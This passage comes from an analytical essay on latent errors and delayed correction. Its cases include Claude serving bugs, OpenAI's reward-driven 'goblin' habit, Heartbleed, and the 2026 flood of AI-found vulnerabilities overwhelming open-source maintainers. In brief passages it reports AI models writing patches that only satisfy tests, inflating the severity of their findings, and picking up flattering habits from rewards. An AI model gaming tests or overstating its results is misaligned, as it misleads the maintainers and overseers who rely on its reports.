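| Token selection | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | Sometimes discarded the likeliest next token |

The token-selection bug was a latent condition in Reason's sense. Claude works out a probability for each possible next token, then picks from the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the likely ones, which dropped the best candidate under certain conditions. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and it also happened to hide this bug. They later removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the related problem, and exposed the deeper bug. It was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools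 could change the result.

The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

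If traffic was steady, a constant 16% rate from August 29 to September 4 would have misrouted five times as many requests in those six days as were misrouted in the previous 24. The true ratio was lower because 16% was the peak, but the increase still shows the value of finding a small error before something makes it larger.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose misrouted answers are wrong 10 percentage points more often than usual. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. That drop would be too small to notice on a 1,000-question test where the model normally gets 80% right, because the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even with 16% misrouted, accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points. Anthropic also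 wasn't continuously running quality tests on the systems that served its users, where the routing errors occurred.

Users did notice, but their reports were confusing. The bugs caused different symptoms on different models and hardware, and the trouble looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). When complaints rose on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Its privacy rules, which protect users, also made some errors harder to trace because they limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The programmer Willison draws attention to this difficulty in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

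Complaints, like test scores, are a weak signal when a fault is rare. Suppose that a million answers a day normally bring 1,000 complaints, give or take 100, and that one misrouted answer in 100 brings an extra complaint. If 0.8% of answers are misrouted, there are 80 more complaints, which is within the normal variation. If 16% are misrouted, there are 1,600 more. The chance of noticing the fault may therefore stay very low for weeks and then jump when the misrouted share rises.

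In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said detailed user reports had helped it find and isolate the bugs. It said it would run more sensitive tests and monitor quality continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Two cases from 2026

Seven months later, Claude Code users again complained for weeks before Anthropic found all the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes. One was a deliberate decision on March 4 to lower the default amount of reasoning, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users soon said that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to see. Most people kept the default, and the company restored the old one on April 7,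 after 34 days. For much of that time, users had already noticed the change and Anthropic was deciding whether it was a mistake.

Another change, made on March 26, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it was doing things. The code had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to notice inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

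In the remaining change, on April 16, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but the complaints led Anthropic to run a broader set of tests, which showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code from March 26. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew which change to show them, whereas a reviewer in daily use has to find the bad change among many good ones.

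OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit during training of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word when they checked the model's verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the increase didn't seem alarming.

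The habit grew, and OpenAI investigated again after GPT-5.4. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, so a Nerdy answer was about 78 times as likely to mention them as any other answer. Training had rewarded the model for a playful style, and answers that mentioned these creatures tended to earn higher rewards. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI used the model's own answers in later training.

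OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. The company then added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit. This treated the symptom in one product but did not undo the training that had caused it.

The mentions of goblins did little harm, and they were easy to count because "goblin" is an unusual word. If a reward made a model slightly more likely to flatter users or understate its uncertainty, that behavior could spread in the same way and be harder to detect.

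### What ended each delay

| Error | Began | People affected noticed something | Whoever could correct it accepted the problem | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT settings | About February 2008 | By August 2009 | August 2009 | A patient's hair loss |
| Horizon's false shortfalls | By 2000 | By 2000 | December 2019, when the court ruled | Litigation |
| Claude's routing | August 5, 2025 | August 2025 | Early September 2025 | Accumulated complaints |

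One patient's complaint of hair loss was enough to alert Cedars-Sinai, because hair loss is visible and has few likely causes soon after a head scan. In the Post Office's accounts, a false shortfall looked exactly like a real one, and hundreds of subpostmasters were unable to prove separately that the system was at fault. The matter was settled only by a court, which could examine Fujitsu's internal records and hear experts on both sides. Claude's users had weaker evidence than the patient or the subpostmasters, since a chatbot can give a bad answer even when it is working normally. But many of them complained in public within a short time, so Anthropic could see a pattern.

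Whether an organization accepts a report of an error also depends on what it stands to lose by admitting the error. Cedars-Sinai risked lawsuits, but continuing the scans would have injured more patients. Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor, which gave the company a reason to take their complaints seriously. For the Post Office, accepting one subpostmaster's account would have cast doubt on debts it had already collected and convictions it had already won. Each new conviction gave it more to lose by believing the next complaint. The chance of acceptance *a* may therefore fall as an error gets older, even while evidence of the error grows.

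This matters for an instruction-following AI because the people it harms may have no authority to instruct it. Herd's proposal gives that authority to a few principals at the developer. Even if they are wise and the AI is perfectly obedient, correcting an error that mainly affects other people depends on whether the principals hear those people and believe them.

An organization can also look for old errors without waiting for a victim to complain. In August 2026, Anthropic searched stored transcripts and found an incident from January that a misconfigured test had made possible. Such a search works only if someone has kept the records and knows what to look for.

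## Old software flaws and the AI systems that now find them

Much old software contains hidden flaws, which are latent conditions in Reason's sense. If an attacker could use such a flaw, security researchers call it a vulnerability. Software doesn't resist correction, so for decades the hard part was noticing that anything was wrong. In 2026 AI systems made flaws much easier to find, and many of the people who repair software couldn't keep up with the discoveries.

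### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. On the last day of 2011, it gained a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message for the other to repeat. The new code didn't check that the length stated in the message matched its actual length. If the stated length was too long, a server could send back extra data from nearby memory, including passwords or encryption keys.

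The mistake, later named Heartbleed, reached users in March 2012. On April 1, 2014, Neel Mehta of Google reported it to OpenSSL, 27 months after it entered the code. Engineers at the security firm Codenomicon found it independently within days. By then, roughly half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

Anyone with an internet connection could have read the code. One other developer had reviewed the change before it went in, and OpenSSL had only one person working on it full time. The flaw took more than two years to find. Fixing the code took less than a week and only a few lines, and OpenSSL released the new version on April 7. Every affected website then had to install it.

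### How long flaws stay hidden

People found Heartbleed quickly by OpenSSL's standards. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. Vulnerabilities stayed in the code for an average of four years before someone found and fixed them, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the 3,663 vulnerabilities it covers stayed unfixed for more than a year.

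These studies probably underestimate how long flaws last, because they can only count flaws that somebody has found. Suppose ten flaws enter a program together, and people find five after two years while the other five are still hidden after 20. A study would report an average lifetime of two years, but the true average would be at least 11.

### Whether enough eyes make bugs shallow

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a program, every bug will be obvious to someone. Chromium has far more paid developers than OpenSSL, and its flaws don't last as long, which fits Raymond's claim. But Chromium's code also changes faster, so less of it is old enough to contain old flaws.

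Shi, Zou and colleagues offer better support in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that the operating system OpenBSD became more secure over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Most of the improvement probably came from people finding and removing old flaws.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

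Even if almost every bug is easy for someone to spot, as the saying goes, that person may never read the code. If each careful reader has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, it takes 45 readers to reach a 90% chance that at least one does. Few projects have 45 people studying every line for security flaws. A company can easily run an AI model over the same code 45 times, though repeated runs of one model will probably miss some of the same flaws.

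### The surge of 2026

AI models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The benchmark consists of already known flaws, so it doesn't measure what share of unknown flaws the models can find. But the number of newly published flaws also rose steeply.

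By mid-November 2026, public records for the year listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). The count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and attributes most of the finds to AI. Another count gives 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

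Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, notes that more organizations can now issue the official identifiers, which explains some of the growth. It can't explain the rise at Microsoft, which fixed about 100 flaws a month until the middle of the year and more than 1,400 in October. The October total exceeded the 1,261 flaws Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits AI models for the volume. It fixed another 1,093 flaws in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

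Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Microsoft repairs its own products with paid staff. Much open-source software depends on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on its disclosure dashboard:

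| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

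*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower number of repairs. It reports that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked 217 flaws as fixed, and that 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the numbers differ because the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the reports.

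That percentage is low partly because so many reports are recent, so older reports give a fairer test. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports will have been wrong, since most had skipped the outside review, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But patching is still slow compared with the 90 days the software industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public.

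VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the numbers damning. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two to over 1,600, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. VulnCheck sells its own data and uses the less favorable count of fixes, but Anthropic agrees about the bottleneck, calling human review the "rate limiting step" and saying it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

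### What takes the time

A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw first has to decide whether it is right. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that AI-written reports went from "slop" to "high quality chaos" around March. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that "the flood keeps coming" and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours.

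Better reports still often misclassify other problems as vulnerabilities. In one week in April, curl's maintainers received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, they rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

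Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of findings, which seems to conflict with this, but they were judging whether a bug was real, and their total includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic may also have sent curl its reports without outside review. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

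Wrong reports use up hours that could go to repairs. Suppose a team has *H* hours a month, needs *t* hours to check a report and a further *f* hours to fix a real flaw, and a share *v* of reports are right. If there are always more reports waiting, the team fixes

*vH*/(*t* + *vf*) flaws a month.

If the team has 100 hours a month and spends three hours checking each report and ten fixing each real flaw, it fixes 7.5 flaws a month when 90% of reports are right and 3.3 when 15% are. Sending it more reports of the same quality doesn't increase the number of fixes. If every report were right and none needed checking, it would fix ten a month.

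One failing example proves that a flaw exists, but fixing it is slow because a good repair has to close every route to the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

AI can write patches too, with mixed results. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few attempts fully succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Companies have had more success with their own code. In three weeks, customers of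 an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, though Anthropic doesn't say how many repairs were complete.

After a maintainer or company releases a patch, users still have to install it. Krebs reports that corporate security teams often test updates first, in case a fix breaks other software, and that Microsoft's huge releases add to their workload.

### Choosing what to fix first

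Finding more flaws can help a team even if it can't fix any more of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers can fix five. If they know of ten, the detection rate *d* is 10% and the chance that a detected flaw gets fixed, *c*, is 50%. If an AI shows them 80, *d* rises to 80% but *c* falls to about 6%, and 95 flaws remain either way. But the maintainers can now choose the worst five of 80 flaws instead of the worst five of ten.

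Choosing which flaws to fix first is valuable because attackers use only a small share of them. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 of the flaws it had counted by mid-November. At that rate, attackers would use about 14 of every 1,000 flaws. A team that fixes 100 of the 1,000 at random will fix one or two of those 14 on average, while a good ranking could put ten of them in the first 100.

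The 1.4% figure is rough because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may still use recently published flaws. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the latter depends partly on who is allowed to issue identifiers. The number of exploited flaws is also growing. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*.

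Teams also have less time to fix published flaws. According to VulnCheck, the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Defenders need the published details to fix a flaw, but attackers can use them to find it.

Since June, a US government directive has required federal agencies to rank flaws by four questions: whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw. Similarly, since October 26 curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them, while it still handles serious ones privately. When one serious report arrived in the autumn,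 curl brought its next release forward by a few weeks, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

### Why detection became cheap here

Finding flaws used to be the main bottleneck in correcting software. For many open-source projects, the bottleneck is now checking reports and making repairs. AI was able to improve detection so quickly because running the program can show that a flaw is real. A model can write an input to test for a possible flaw, run the program, and drop the possible flaw from its list if the program handles the input correctly. Anyone who distrusts the model can repeat the test, as Anthropic's outside firms do, without relying on the model's reasoning. Developers can also train models on such tests, since the result doesn't depend on whether a human rater found the answer convincing.

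Even for software, this works only when people agree on what counts as misbehavior. A crash is easy to recognize, but curl's maintainers still have to decide whether it endangers anyone. Other flaws don't cause a crash, as with the billing program in the coding experiment that ignored refunds.

Much of the work people might give an instruction-following AI, such as legal advice or safety assessments, has no such test. AI reviewers can produce thousands of objections to it, but an expert would have to judge each one by argument, and the backlog could grow even faster than curl's.
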